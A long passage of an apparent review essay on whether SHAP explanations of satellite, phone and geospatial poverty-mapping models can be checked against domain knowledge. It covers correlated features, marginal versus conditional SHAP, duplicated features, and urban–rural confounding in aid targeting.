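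The researchers covered a 10 km by 10 km square around each cluster with satellite images with pixels 30 cm wide. They ran an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, over the images. It was trained on xView, a public collection of satellite images with about one million labelled objects, and it sorted what it found into ten classes, including buildings, trucks, passenger vehicles and maritime vessels. In Uganda it made 768,404 detections. Boosted trees then predicted consumption, using the ten class counts as features.

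To test the model, the researchers held out one cluster at a time and removed from the training data any cluster whose images overlapped with its own. The squared correlation between predicted and surveyed consumption was 0.54, compared with 0.41 for an earlier method that used features without names. Ayush and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, at least for this problem. Hall and colleagues say that only this study and a follow-up, among those in the field, make clear which visible features affect the predictions.

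Trucks had the largest SHAP values overall, followed by passenger vehicles, maritime vessels and engineering vehicles, which had similar importance. High truck counts raised the predicted consumption and low counts lowered it. In the appendix, the researchers explain that regions with many trucks have better roads and better connections to nearby regions, which they say makes those regions wealthier. Two satellite images accompany the explanation, one of a better-off region with many trucks and one of a poor region with few.

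This is a reasonable account, but roads are not among the ten features, and two images can illustrate a link between trucks and roads but can't establish it. The researchers could have compared truck counts with road density across all 320 clusters. Trucks might also be common near quarries, plantations, border crossings or large towns, and each would suggest a different reason for the same positive SHAP values.

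Maritime vessels matter about as much as cars, which is surprising because Uganda has no coast, and the researchers do not explain it. Some of the detections could be real boats at busy landing sites, since Uganda has large lakes, including part of Lake Victoria, and the class covers fishing boats, motorboats and ferries as well as container ships and oil tankers. But most of the country is not on a lakeshore. The researchers use the feature in their main dependence plot and report that, among clusters with few trucks, those that also had few vessels got lower SHAP values for trucks, but they do not discuss what the vessels were.

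Many of them may not have been vessels. Ayush and colleagues tested the detector on xView images that it had not trained on. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds most of the objects in a class and raises few false alarms. It was 0.42 for passenger vehicles and 0.40 for buildings, but only 0.27 for trucks and 0.24 for maritime vessels. A feature called "trucks" is therefore a count of the things that the detector labeled as trucks, including a good number of errors. The score of 0.27 is not the share of reported trucks that were real, since that share depends on the confidence level required for the detector to report an object.

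The detector's performance in Uganda is even less certain, because no labelled images of the country existed. The researchers labelled ten images by hand and found that the detector picked up about 45% of the trucks and 50% of the buildings, somewhat less than in the xView test. They did not report a similar test for vessels, or how many of the objects detected as trucks were something else.

Another of their experiments varied how confident the detector had to be before it counted an object. A threshold of 0.6 gave the best result, but the squared correlation stayed at around 0.3 to 0.5 even with very low thresholds, when the detector counts many objects it is unsure about. The counts evidently remain useful for prediction when many of the labels are doubtful, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the feature called "trucks" measures trucks. The researchers also suggest that the ratios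 between classes may be more informative than the counts, which would be another reason not to interpret the truck count alone.

The verdict does not address some results in the appendix. Predicted consumption changed little as the number of buildings rose. Someone who expects denser places to be richer would call this a mismatch, and buildings were among the objects the detector recognised best. Predicted consumption also changed little with the number of engineering vehicles, although they ranked among the top four features. A feature can have sizeable SHAP values without a clear upward or downward trend, but then there is no sign to compare with an expectation.

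The researchers added an ablation test, which measures how a model performs without one of its inputs. They trained the model on all ten counts, then set one count at a time to zero in the test clusters and recorded the new squared correlation. Removing the truck count lowered the correlation most, which agrees with the SHAP ranking. SHAP values describe only the model's output, whereas the ablation compares that output with surveyed consumption, so it also shows that the truck count helped the model order the held-out clusters correctly.

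The test is not fully independent of SHAP. Both methods examine the same model, and a feature that moves the predictions a lot will often damage them a lot when its values change. Setting trucks to zero also creates places that rarely exist, such as a busy town with hundreds of cars and no trucks. And because the researchers did not retrain the model, the drop doesn't show whether it could have used passenger vehicles instead. The ablation supports the claim that the model relies on the truck count, but it doesn't show whether the counted objects are trucks or whether they matter because of roads.

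Ayush and colleagues say in their abstract that the two analyses "reveal intuitive relationships between object counts and poverty predictions". This is true of trucks, but the result for vessels is at best unexplained. The study still supports Watmough and colleagues' preference for named features, though Ayush and colleagues did not intend it to. Anyone who knows Uganda can see that boats are a strange driver of predicted consumption and ask to see the images. They would have no reason to ask if the same SHAP values belonged to an anonymous feature from a neural network.

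### The same check in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still judge models by whether the features driving their predictions look sensible, though not always with SHAP or with features that people can name. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* uses pictures of what its neural network responds to. The pictures separate towns, road networks and farmland from natural background, which the researchers describe as "an interpretable basis for its wealth inference capabilities". They can be checked only against the expectation that a wealth model should respond to features related to economic activity. That expectation doesn't specify a sign, shape or rank, so a model that linked roads to the wrong level of wealth could pass as easily as a correct one.

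*SatBLIP* (2026) computes SHAP values for a model that predicts an index of social vulnerability from written descriptions of satellite images. The model's inputs are the dimensions of a text embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent each description. The researchers concede that these dimensions are "not directly interpretable" but say that they capture meaningful patterns such as building density and vegetation. The check against domain knowledge can't get past its first step because it needs named features.

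*Equitable AI* compares wealth models for households headed by men and by women. It measures a feature's importance by how much it helps the trees split the training data and by how much accuracy falls when its values change. In both models, nighttime light and urban area ranked first, and population also ranked high. The remaining features differed so little in importance that the researchers found it hard to identify clear trends or real-world associations. Reporting this is more informative than claiming general agreement with domain knowledge, because readers learn which part of the ranking they can interpret.

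A SHAP ranking can also look the same whether or not the accuracy test is sound. *Household-level food-insecurity prediction from experience-scale surveys and open geospatial data* describes a model for Nigeria in which household wealth had 30.6% of the total mean absolute SHAP value, as most people would expect. Latitude and longitude together had 19.8%. Their share barely changed when the researchers kept each cluster together instead of splitting the data by household, which can put neighbours from one cluster into both the training and the test data. The researchers conclude that SHAP shares alone do not reveal this kind of leakage.

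The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 studies is *Measuring Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status from Sky and Street* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of neighbourhoods in Beijing. The researchers predicted income, education, housing and other indicators from satellite and street-level images, with survey data for 418 zones. They computed SHAP values for the tree-based part of their model and grouped the inputs into categories such as greenery, building density and façade appearance. Greenery raised predicted income, which they call consistent with "the well-documented association between intra-urban greening and affluence". Façades and building density had the largest SHAP values for income, but the researchers do not compare either with a prior expectation about income.

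Li and colleagues also offer an explanation for why one indicator had no strong driver. For the share of households with a Beijing hukou, the registration that gives residents access to local public services, no group of features had a mean absolute SHAP value above 0.15. They find this consistent with hukou being a legal status that buildings reflect only loosely, and they call it the hardest indicator to predict, with an average error of 10.0%. But by the same measure, their model's error for the share of people with tertiary education was 25%. It is reasonable to think that legal status is hard to see in images, but the errors do not support this in the way the researchers claim.

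As well as using SHAP, Li and colleagues looked at where the model's income predictions were furthest from the survey. They found that the model underestimated incomes in old neighbourhoods next to top-ranked primary schools, where families pay high prices for unremarkable buildings to get school places. Knowledge of Beijing explained the error, but the researchers needed the surveyed incomes to detect it.

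## How correlated features change which driver gets the credit

Lights, 4G use, supermarkets and surface temperature all raised predicted wealth in the Philippine study, but all four tend to be higher in towns, which makes them hard to credit separately. If bright places nearly always have many 4G users, a model can make almost the same predictions from lights, 4G use or a mixture of the two. The SHAP values then depend partly on which of these the trained model happens to use, and partly on how the SHAP calculation fills in the features it treats as unknown.

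### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Marginal and conditional SHAP both use Shapley's formula and differ only in the value function. Write f for the model, x_S for the place's own values of the features in coalition S, and X_R for the remaining features, which vary from place to place. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here E stands for an average over the reference places. The values for X_R come from all of them, whatever the known features are. The conditional value function is

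v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The part after the bar restricts the average to places that share the known values. To find v(4G) for a place with high 4G use, marginal SHAP takes brightness from places of every kind, while conditional SHAP takes it only from places with high 4G use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

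Suppose a model predicts a wealth index of 20 + 60 × lights, where lights is 1 for a bright place and 0 for a dark one. The formula does not include 4G use. Half of all places are bright, half have high 4G use, and 90% of the places with high 4G use are bright. For a bright place with high 4G use, the prediction is 80 and the baseline is 50, so the SHAP values for lights and 4G use must add up to 30.

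| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 50 | 50 |
| v(lights) | 80 | 80 |
| v(4G) | 50 | 20 + 60 × 0.9 = 74 |
| v(lights, 4G) | 80 | 80 |
| SHAP value of lights | (30 + 30) / 2 = 30 | (30 + 6) / 2 = 18 |
| SHAP value of 4G use | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | (24 + 0) / 2 = 12 |

Conditional SHAP credits 4G use for the information it carries about lights. A place with high 4G use is probably bright, so knowing that 4G use is high raises the expected prediction from 50 to 74. 4G use gets those 24 points if it is added before lights, but nothing if it is added after, because lights already determine the prediction.

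In this example, 4G use would pass a domain-knowledge check even though the model doesn't use it. Its conditional SHAP value is +12 wherever 4G use is high and −12 wherever it is low, so an analyst would see the expected sign, a sensible shape and second place in the ranking. In the same way, a model of the Philippines that used only lights could also show positive relationships for 4G use, supermarkets and surface temperature.

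More data would not remove the effect, because it is part of what conditional SHAP measures. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, simulated a case where a feature the model used had a correlation of 0.8 with one it did not use, the same correlation as between lights and 4G use in the example. The importance measure divided up the variance of the model's predictions, which was 5 in total. The unused feature got 1.28 of this under the conditional version and 0 under the marginal one. Its conditional estimate was significantly above zero in all 60 repetitions.

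Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function in 2017, but the method they proposed for estimating it computes the marginal one, according to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) in *shapr*. Nearly all packages still compute marginal values. When the analyst supplies no background data, the SHAP program uses TreeSHAP with training counts. This method was an attempt at conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues describe it as often severely biased. It also can't credit a feature that appears in none of the trees, as Kumar and colleagues note, so it would give 4G use a value of zero in the example.

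Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that the version with training counts matches neither of the other two, even with very large data sets. They built two small decision trees that make the same prediction for every input. One tree tests the first feature at the top and the other tests the second, and the two opening tests would score almost equally well during training. TreeSHAP with training counts ranked a different feature first for the two trees in at least 27% of cases. Marginal SHAP gave both trees the same values. An analyst who leaves out the background data may therefore get a ranking that depends on the order of the tests in the trees as well as on the predictions.

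### Identical predictions, different drivers

The first example had a right answer about which features the model used. Now suppose that every real place is either bright with high 4G use or dark with low 4G use, and that half are of each kind. L stands for lights and G for 4G use, and each is 0 or 1. Three models make identical predictions for all these places. The table gives their SHAP values for a bright place with high 4G use, with lights first and 4G use second.

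| Model | Bright, high 4G | Dark, low 4G | Dark, high 4G (never observed) | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 60L | 80 | 20 | 20 | (30, 0) | (15, 15) |
| 20 + 30L + 30G | 80 | 20 | 50 | (15, 15) | (15, 15) |
| 20 + 90L − 30G | 80 | 20 | −10 | (45, −15) | (15, 15) |

An analyst who expects 4G use to raise predicted wealth would approve the second model, question the first and probably reject the third. Yet no survey of these places could show that one model predicts better than another. A mismatch with expectations can therefore mislead as easily as a match. The negative value for 4G use in the third model accurately describes its formula, but it doesn't mean that the model predicts too little wealth for well-connected places, because it predicts 80 for each of them.

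The analyst would still have a reason to prefer the second model if the map will cover other countries. In a dark village with a new 4G mast, the third model would predict an International Wealth Index of −10, which is below the bottom of the scale. The analyst could see a sign of this in the marginal SHAP values, although nothing in the training data shows whether such villages exist. Conditional SHAP values would not reveal the problem, because they depend only on what a model predicts for places like those in the data and so are the same for all three models.

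Linear regression can easily produce something like the third model when two features nearly coincide, because a few unusual places then determine how the weight is divided between them. Decision trees are less likely to do so when the features coincide exactly. Once a tree has split on lights, 4G use doesn't vary within either branch, so the tree can't split on it. But the tree could just as well have split on 4G use first, and chance may determine which feature it uses.

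Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied how often this kind of chance changes a SHAP ranking and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the order of two interchangeable features half of the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* also proves, with a computer check, that if equally good models put two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature). A ranking that stays the same across those models must be wrong about one of them, unless it ties the two features, which makes it incomplete.

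How the credit is split also depends on the type of model. In boosted trees, whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to choose captures most of their shared signal, leaving little for later trees. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised analysis, the chosen feature ends up 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is their correlation. That is a factor of 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and 5.3 at 0.9, even though the two features are equally informative. In a random forest, the trees grow independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees rises. The Ugandan ranking came from boosted trees, so another random seed could plausibly have reordered features that were close in importance, such as passenger vehicles and maritime vessels.

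Caraker and colleagues show that the theorem's impossibility result still holds for conditional SHAP whenever the features have equal causal effects. In the example, conditional SHAP gives lights and 4G use 15 points each, so it ties them instead of ranking them.

### What a duplicate feature does

An analyst can also change the ranking by adding a feature. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two features, A and B, and add a third, C, that is always identical to B. Under the conditional value function, B and C get equal values, but these differ from B's original value and generally don't add up to it. A's value changes too.

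The earlier invented model with a bonus for having both features shows how much this can matter. Where both were high, lights got 22.5 points and 4G use got 17.5. Let "lights" be mean brightness, and add maximum brightness as a third feature that always coincides with it. There are now six orders in which the features can join:

- 4G use joins first in two orders and adds 15 points. In the other four, at least one measure of brightness is already known, and 4G use adds 20. Its SHAP value is (2 × 15 + 4 × 20) / 6 = 18.3.
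- Mean brightness adds 20 points in the two orders where it joins first and 25 in the one order where it joins straight after 4G use. In the remaining three, maximum brightness is already known and it adds nothing. Its SHAP value is (2 × 20 + 25) / 6 = 10.8.
- Maximum brightness also gets 10.8.

No prediction has changed, but 4G use has moved from second place to first. The two brightness values add up to 21.7, slightly less than the original 22.5. Kumar and colleagues give the example of two fairness audits of effectively the same model, which would report different numbers depending on whether the auditors counted the copy as a feature.

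Marginal SHAP avoids the problem if the model doesn't use the copy, because the copy then gets a value of zero and the other values don't change. But if some trees split on mean brightness and others on maximum brightness, marginal SHAP also divides the credit between them. Poverty models often contain groups of near-copies, such as the 36 nighttime light statistics that Espín-Noboa and colleagues collected. A feature without near-copies, such as the share of schools with water, can rank above each light statistic even if light as a whole matters far more. This is one reason to group related features.

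### Dark city centres and other impossible places

Marginal SHAP gives zero credit to a feature the model doesn't use, but it has to evaluate the model on combinations of features that rarely or never occur. Suppose it is explaining a city centre and needs the value of a coalition that includes 4G use and shops but not lights. It keeps the city centre's many shops and 4G users and takes the brightness from a randomly chosen reference place. Often that place is an unlit village, so the model has to predict the wealth of a dark city centre. In the first example, only 10% of real places with high 4G use are dark, but marginal SHAP treats half of them as dark when it computes v(4G).

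Some combinations are logically impossible. If mean and maximum brightness are separate features, the program may combine the mean of a city with the maximum of a village, creating a place whose mean brightness exceeds its maximum. Kumar and colleagues describe a model in which one feature is the product of two others, so almost every substitution makes the three values inconsistent. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives examples from data about people, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

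A model still returns a prediction for such a place. A tree that splits on lights first groups the dark city centre with other dark places, which were mostly villages among the training clusters, and predicts a low wealth index. A tree that splits on shops first may group it with prosperous towns. The two trees could give the same predictions for every real place and very different ones for this one. Marginal SHAP includes these predictions in its average, so part of a feature's SHAP value may reflect predictions for places that don't exist.

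*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines this problem for methods that shuffle a feature's values, and concludes that they mislead when a flexible model is fitted to correlated features. Wealth models usually meet both conditions. Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Slack and co-authors, who deliberately built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations that one SHAP program, KernelSHAP, creates. The explanations made the models look fair. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can hide its behaviour on real ones.

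However, what counts as impossible depends on where people will use the model. A power cut can make a city centre dark, and a phone company can bring 4G to a village that has no street lights. If a map is meant to cover such places, the model's predictions there matter, even though the training data included no such places.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about which version to use, since each has a serious defect. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal SHAP on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, in the sense that changing an input can change the output. To measure what an input contributes, one should therefore set it to a value without changing the distribution of the other inputs. Averaging the model's output over that distribution gives the marginal value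 function.

Janzing and colleagues give an example similar to the one with the three models. Their model is f = x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ half of the credit although the model never uses it. They consider this an error, and they wrote the paper partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

This argument is about what causes the model's prediction. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm, and they assume nothing about how the true characteristics affect each other. According to SHAP's documentation, which cites their paper, the marginal setting handles dependent features by "the rules dictated by causal inference." A reader could easily take this to mean that SHAP values show what causes wealth, but they show only how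 the entered numbers affect the prediction.

The argument for conditional SHAP is that it avoids evaluating the model on places with impossible combinations of features. Jullum and colleagues argue that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance, and that conditional values give more realistic explanations because they account for how features vary together. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports experimental evidence against evaluating models away from realistic data and proposes two ways to avoid doing so. One trains a second model to fill in missing features realistically, and the other learns the value function directly.

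Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They call marginal SHAP "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, and conditional SHAP "true to the data" because it spreads credit over correlated features that are all informative. They tested each method in a setting meant to suit it.

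For the first test, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. They then imagined applicants replacing their own values with average ones, one feature at a time, starting with the feature that had the largest SHAP value. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is a useful illustration, but the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better because, for a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average.

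In the second test, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a form of regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, because it also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. But they got a similar benefit from marginal SHAP by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a related regression that keeps several correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

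Giving credit to features a model doesn't use can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave the index some importance because it varies with waist circumference and other features the model did use. They suggest using this to detect hidden bias. An aid agency could use conditional SHAP to check whether predicted wealth varies with ethnicity in a model that has no ethnicity feature. A simple correlation between predictions and ethnicity would also reveal this, as Chen and colleagues concede for their own case.

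Later work has not settled the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), two of whom had earlier argued for marginal SHAP with Janzing, criticise both versions in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They criticise marginal SHAP for its sensitivity to what a model does outside the data, and conditional SHAP for depending too heavily on the data's distribution. Their compromise, ManifoldShap, intervenes on features as marginal SHAP does but evaluates the model only where realistic data exist. Gnasso, who prefers the conditional version for learning which features carry information, writes that the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two versions estimate different things. According to *Null importance* (2026), even the meaning of a SHAP value of zero depends entirely on the value function.

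Marginal SHAP seems the better choice for a domain-knowledge check on a wealth model if the aim is to describe the model. An analyst who wants to know whether the model relies on 4G use would be misled if 4G use got credit only because it is correlated with lights. Conditional SHAP suits an analyst who wants to know which characteristics of a place are informative about its predicted wealth, whether or not the model uses them. Either way, the paper should name the version it uses, as Sarpong and Commey recommend.

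Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute, because it needs the average prediction for every combination of known features, and few real places may share the exact values of any combination. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, made this easier with TabPFN, a neural network that can estimate each average without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests and only slightly worse than the best in the others. But the number of averages still doubles with every added feature, and they used only small data sets, such as a simulation with eight features. With well over a hundred features, an analyst would have to sample the combinations or merge features first. Very strong correlations can make confidence intervals unreliable even with few features. At a correlation of 0.9, Gnasso's 95% confidence intervals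 contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time for the two correlated features.

### How far rankings drift in a simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino measured the effect of correlation on a larger scale. They used two kinds of artificial data, one with independent features and one with correlated features, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the true weights were known.

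The study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network to each data set, then ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods. It compared each ranking with the true weights using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and negative when the orders tend to be reversed. It did this 500 times and reported the agreement for the top ten features.

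With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for all methods. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and the model, and it was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up. Cickovic and Serafino warn that ranking such features highly encourages people to build explanations around variables that played no real role.

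The median absolute correlation between two features was only about 0.20, but some pairs were more strongly correlated and may have caused much of the misattribution. Wealth models probably have more such pairs, because many of their features measure the same light or the same town.

Some of the disagreement in the simulation may come from the models rather than from SHAP, and the simulation does not show how much. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned. If a random forest relied on the wrong one of two correlated features, a faithful explanation would credit that feature and score badly. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, they tested whether the explanations were true to the data.

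In linear regression, a feature's mean absolute marginal SHAP value is the size of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. If all features vary equally and the regression estimates the coefficients well, the SHAP ranking must match the true ranking, however strongly the features are correlated. A poor match would have to come from badly estimated coefficients, features that vary by different amounts, or a different version of SHAP.

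Whether the error comes from the model or the explanation makes little difference to someone using a SHAP plot to learn what distinguishes rich places from poor ones, since the ranking is unreliable either way. It matters more to an analyst checking the model. If the model has relied on the wrong feature, an accurate SHAP plot will show it, but the analyst may have no reason to object because lights and 4G use both look like sensible drivers.

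## When the model has mainly learned to tell town from countryside

Towns are richer than the countryside on average, so a model can predict wealth fairly well just by identifying urban places. Each feature it uses for this will have the sign that people expect. Most of the reasons Ledesma and colleagues gave for the signs they found describe differences between city and countryside, so they would fit equally well if the model couldn't distinguish a rich district of Manila from a poor one.

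### A model that only detects towns

In an invented country, half of the survey clusters are urban and half are rural. Half of the urban clusters have a wealth index of 80 and the rest have 40, while half of the rural clusters have 30 and the rest have 10. All the urban clusters are bright at night and all the rural ones are dark. The model uses only night-time lights, and it predicts the average wealth index of each group, which is 60 for the bright clusters and 20 for the dark ones.

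| Place | True index | Prediction | SHAP value of lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer urban cluster | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| Poorer urban cluster | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Better-off village | 30 | 20 | −20 |
| Poorest village | 10 | 20 | −20 |

The average squared error is (400 + 400 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 250. The true values have a mean of 40 and a variance of (1,600 + 0 + 100 + 900) / 4 = 650, so R² is 1 − 250/650 = 0.62. R² is zero among towns alone and among villages alone, because the model predicts its group's average for each place.

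The baseline is 40, so the SHAP value for lights is +20 in every town and −20 in every village, as domain knowledge suggests. These values are also faithful, since the model's predictions depend only on lights. But the model gives every town the same prediction, so an agency that worked only in towns could do just as well by choosing its districts at random.

A dependence plot could help reveal that the model is mainly telling towns from villages. If brightness varied within each group, the SHAP value of lights would jump from −20 to +20 at some threshold and stay flat on both sides. With real data, a model may detect towns using a dozen features, each with its own threshold, and the jumps can blend into what looks like a gradual rise. Changing the reference places can also help. If all of them are towns, the baseline becomes 60 and the SHAP value of lights falls to zero in every town.

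A model trained on squared error tends to learn this contrast first. Separating towns from villages lowers the average squared error from 650 to 250. Telling the richer towns from the poorer ones would remove another 200, and telling the two kinds of village apart would remove only 50. An agency looking for the poorest places most needs to distinguish between the villages, but that distinction accounts for less than 8% of the variance that R² measures.

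### Ten countries

Real models do better than this, but often not by as much as their national scores suggest. The most thorough evidence comes from *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, in which Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock examined ten countries. They used the DHS wealth index for Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, an asset index they built for Mexico, estimated consumption for India, and household income for the United States. They call all four measures "wealth".

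The researchers described each place by 4,000 numerical features, which an untrained neural network with random weights computed from satellite images. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to three-quarters of the places in a country and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 100 times with new random splits.

Across whole countries, the average rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was between 0.71 and 0.83. Among urban places alone it ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and among rural places from 0.40 to 0.82. In every country, the correlation for at least one of the two groups was more than 0.09 below the national figure. It was weaker among rural places in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and among urban places in the other seven countries.

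To see how far the urban–rural contrast could explain the national scores, the researchers trained another model to predict whether a place was urban. They then used its output, a number between 0 and 1, to rank places by wealth.

| Country | Rank correlation with wealth: wealth model | Urban model | Official urban label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
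| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In Honduras, Indonesia and Peru, a model trained only to tell urban from rural places, without any wealth data, ranked places by wealth nearly as well as a model trained on wealth. In India and the United States it did much worse, so the wealth models there must have learned much more than urban status. In Nigeria the urban model tracked wealth better than the official urban label did. One likely reason is that the model's output is graded, so it can separate a large city from a small town, while the label puts both in the same category.

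The evidence does not show that the Honduran wealth model detects only towns. Two models can achieve similar scores in different ways, and the correlations within urban and rural areas were well above zero in all ten countries. Even a model that was equally accurate everywhere would have lower correlations within these groups than nationally, because places within one group differ less from each other. Suppose a better model of the invented country had an average squared error of 50 in towns and villages alike. Its R² would be 0.92 nationally, 0.88 among towns and 0.50 among villages, since the variance to be explained is 650, 400 and 100 respectively. A lower score within groups therefore partly reflects the smaller variance there. It is still the relevant score for someone choosing among villages, because it compares the model's errors with the differences between villages.

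Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock did not use SHAP, and nobody could have checked their 4,000 unnamed features against domain knowledge, so what follows is an inference from their results. If recognising towns is enough for a rank correlation of 0.75 in Honduras, a model there with named features could probably reach a similar score by using lights, population and road density to identify towns. All three would rank high and have the expected sign. The good national score and the sensible SHAP plot would both come from separating towns from countryside, and an aid agency could not learn from either whether the model can rank villages.

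### Who would miss out on aid

The same researchers simulated aid programmes that select the 20% of places with the lowest predicted wealth. When a programme covered a whole country, 54–71% of the selected places were truly among the poorest 20%. The range was 46–65% for programmes covering only urban areas and 38–73% for those covering only rural areas. Random selection would get 20% right.

They also compared the share of rural places among those the predictions selected with the share the survey data would have produced. The predictions made the rural share one to five percentage points too low in eight countries, and two to three points too high in the Philippines and the United States. Most of the poorest places in the Philippines are rural, so even this small gap cut the number of urban places in the programme by about a third, from 9.7% of all selected places according to the survey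 to 6.4% with the predictions.

The researchers think two tendencies are at work. Models tend to predict values too close to the average, so poor villages look less poor than they are and lose aid. Models that rely heavily on urban status also overestimate the wealth of poor urban districts, which then lose aid. To separate the two effects, the researchers added random noise to the surveyed wealth, as large on average as the model's errors. In the Philippines and the United States, the noisy figures ranked rural places too high, whereas the satellite predictions ranked them too low. Random error would therefore have pushed the predictions in the opposite direction. This supports the explanation that the Philippine model missed some of the urban poor because it associated built-up areas with wealth, though the researchers present this only as a possible cause.

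Estimates for East Africa also tend towards the average. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that models applied to unsurveyed areas overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector. They underestimated it in wealthier, more urban and more diversified ones. Spatial methods, which allow for differences between regions, improved overall accuracy but hardly helped where the models had performed badly.

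The model in the invented country has a different fault. It overestimates the poorest villages and underestimates the better-off ones, but its rural predictions are right on average. If it predicted 55 for towns and 25 for villages, it would overestimate villages by five points on average, much as Ru and colleagues describe. The SHAP value of lights would shrink from ±20 to ±15 but keep its sign everywhere, so an analyst comparing signs with expectations couldn't tell the biased model from the unbiased one. Checking the size wouldn't help either, because nobody has a prior belief about whether it should be 15 or 20.

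Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tried to correct the predictions by adding one constant for urban places and another for rural ones, so that each group's average matched the survey. This often brought the selection closer to the right one when they used official urban labels, but in most countries it brought no significant improvement when they used labels predicted from the satellite images. They suggest that predicted urban status may add little to a wealth prediction that already depends on much the same information. In the Philippines, the correction can make the results worse even with official labels, because it widens the gap between urban and rural predictions, and the model already overestimated the wealth of poor urban districts.

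### Phone records and a Sri Lankan model with named features

The drop within groups also occurs when the features come from phone records instead of satellite images. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) linked survey answers to phone records, with the respondents' consent, and predicted an asset index from around 2,000 measures of phone use. In their nationally representative samples from Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.44–0.60. It was 0.33–0.51 for urban people alone and 0.32–0.37 for rural people alone. The pattern is comparable with that from the ten countries, but the levels are not, because these models predict the wealth of individual phone users' households, which is harder than predicting the average of a cluster.

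A random forest that maps poverty in Sri Lanka is closer to the models people check with SHAP, because many of its features have names. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, its map of 13,985 small administrative divisions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a census-based asset index. In repeated tests on held-out areas, the correlation was 0.76 among rural divisions and 0.52 among urban ones.

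The training labels may have contributed. The researchers trained the model to recognise divisions with an index below a cut-off, and all 1,925 of these were rural, so the model had no urban examples labelled poor to learn from. The researchers note that this doesn't mean Sri Lanka has no urban poverty. They add that a narrow range of index values among urban divisions may also lower the correlation. They think that targeting aid within cities requires a measure that captures deprivation there.

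The contrast between town and countryside is strong in these data. One of their comparison rankings selected the most densely populated quarter of divisions, which included only 1.6% of the poorest quarter by this index. A random selection would have included 25%. A model trained on this index is therefore likely to associate density with wealth, and its SHAP plot would match the usual belief about density, even though slums are both dense and poor.

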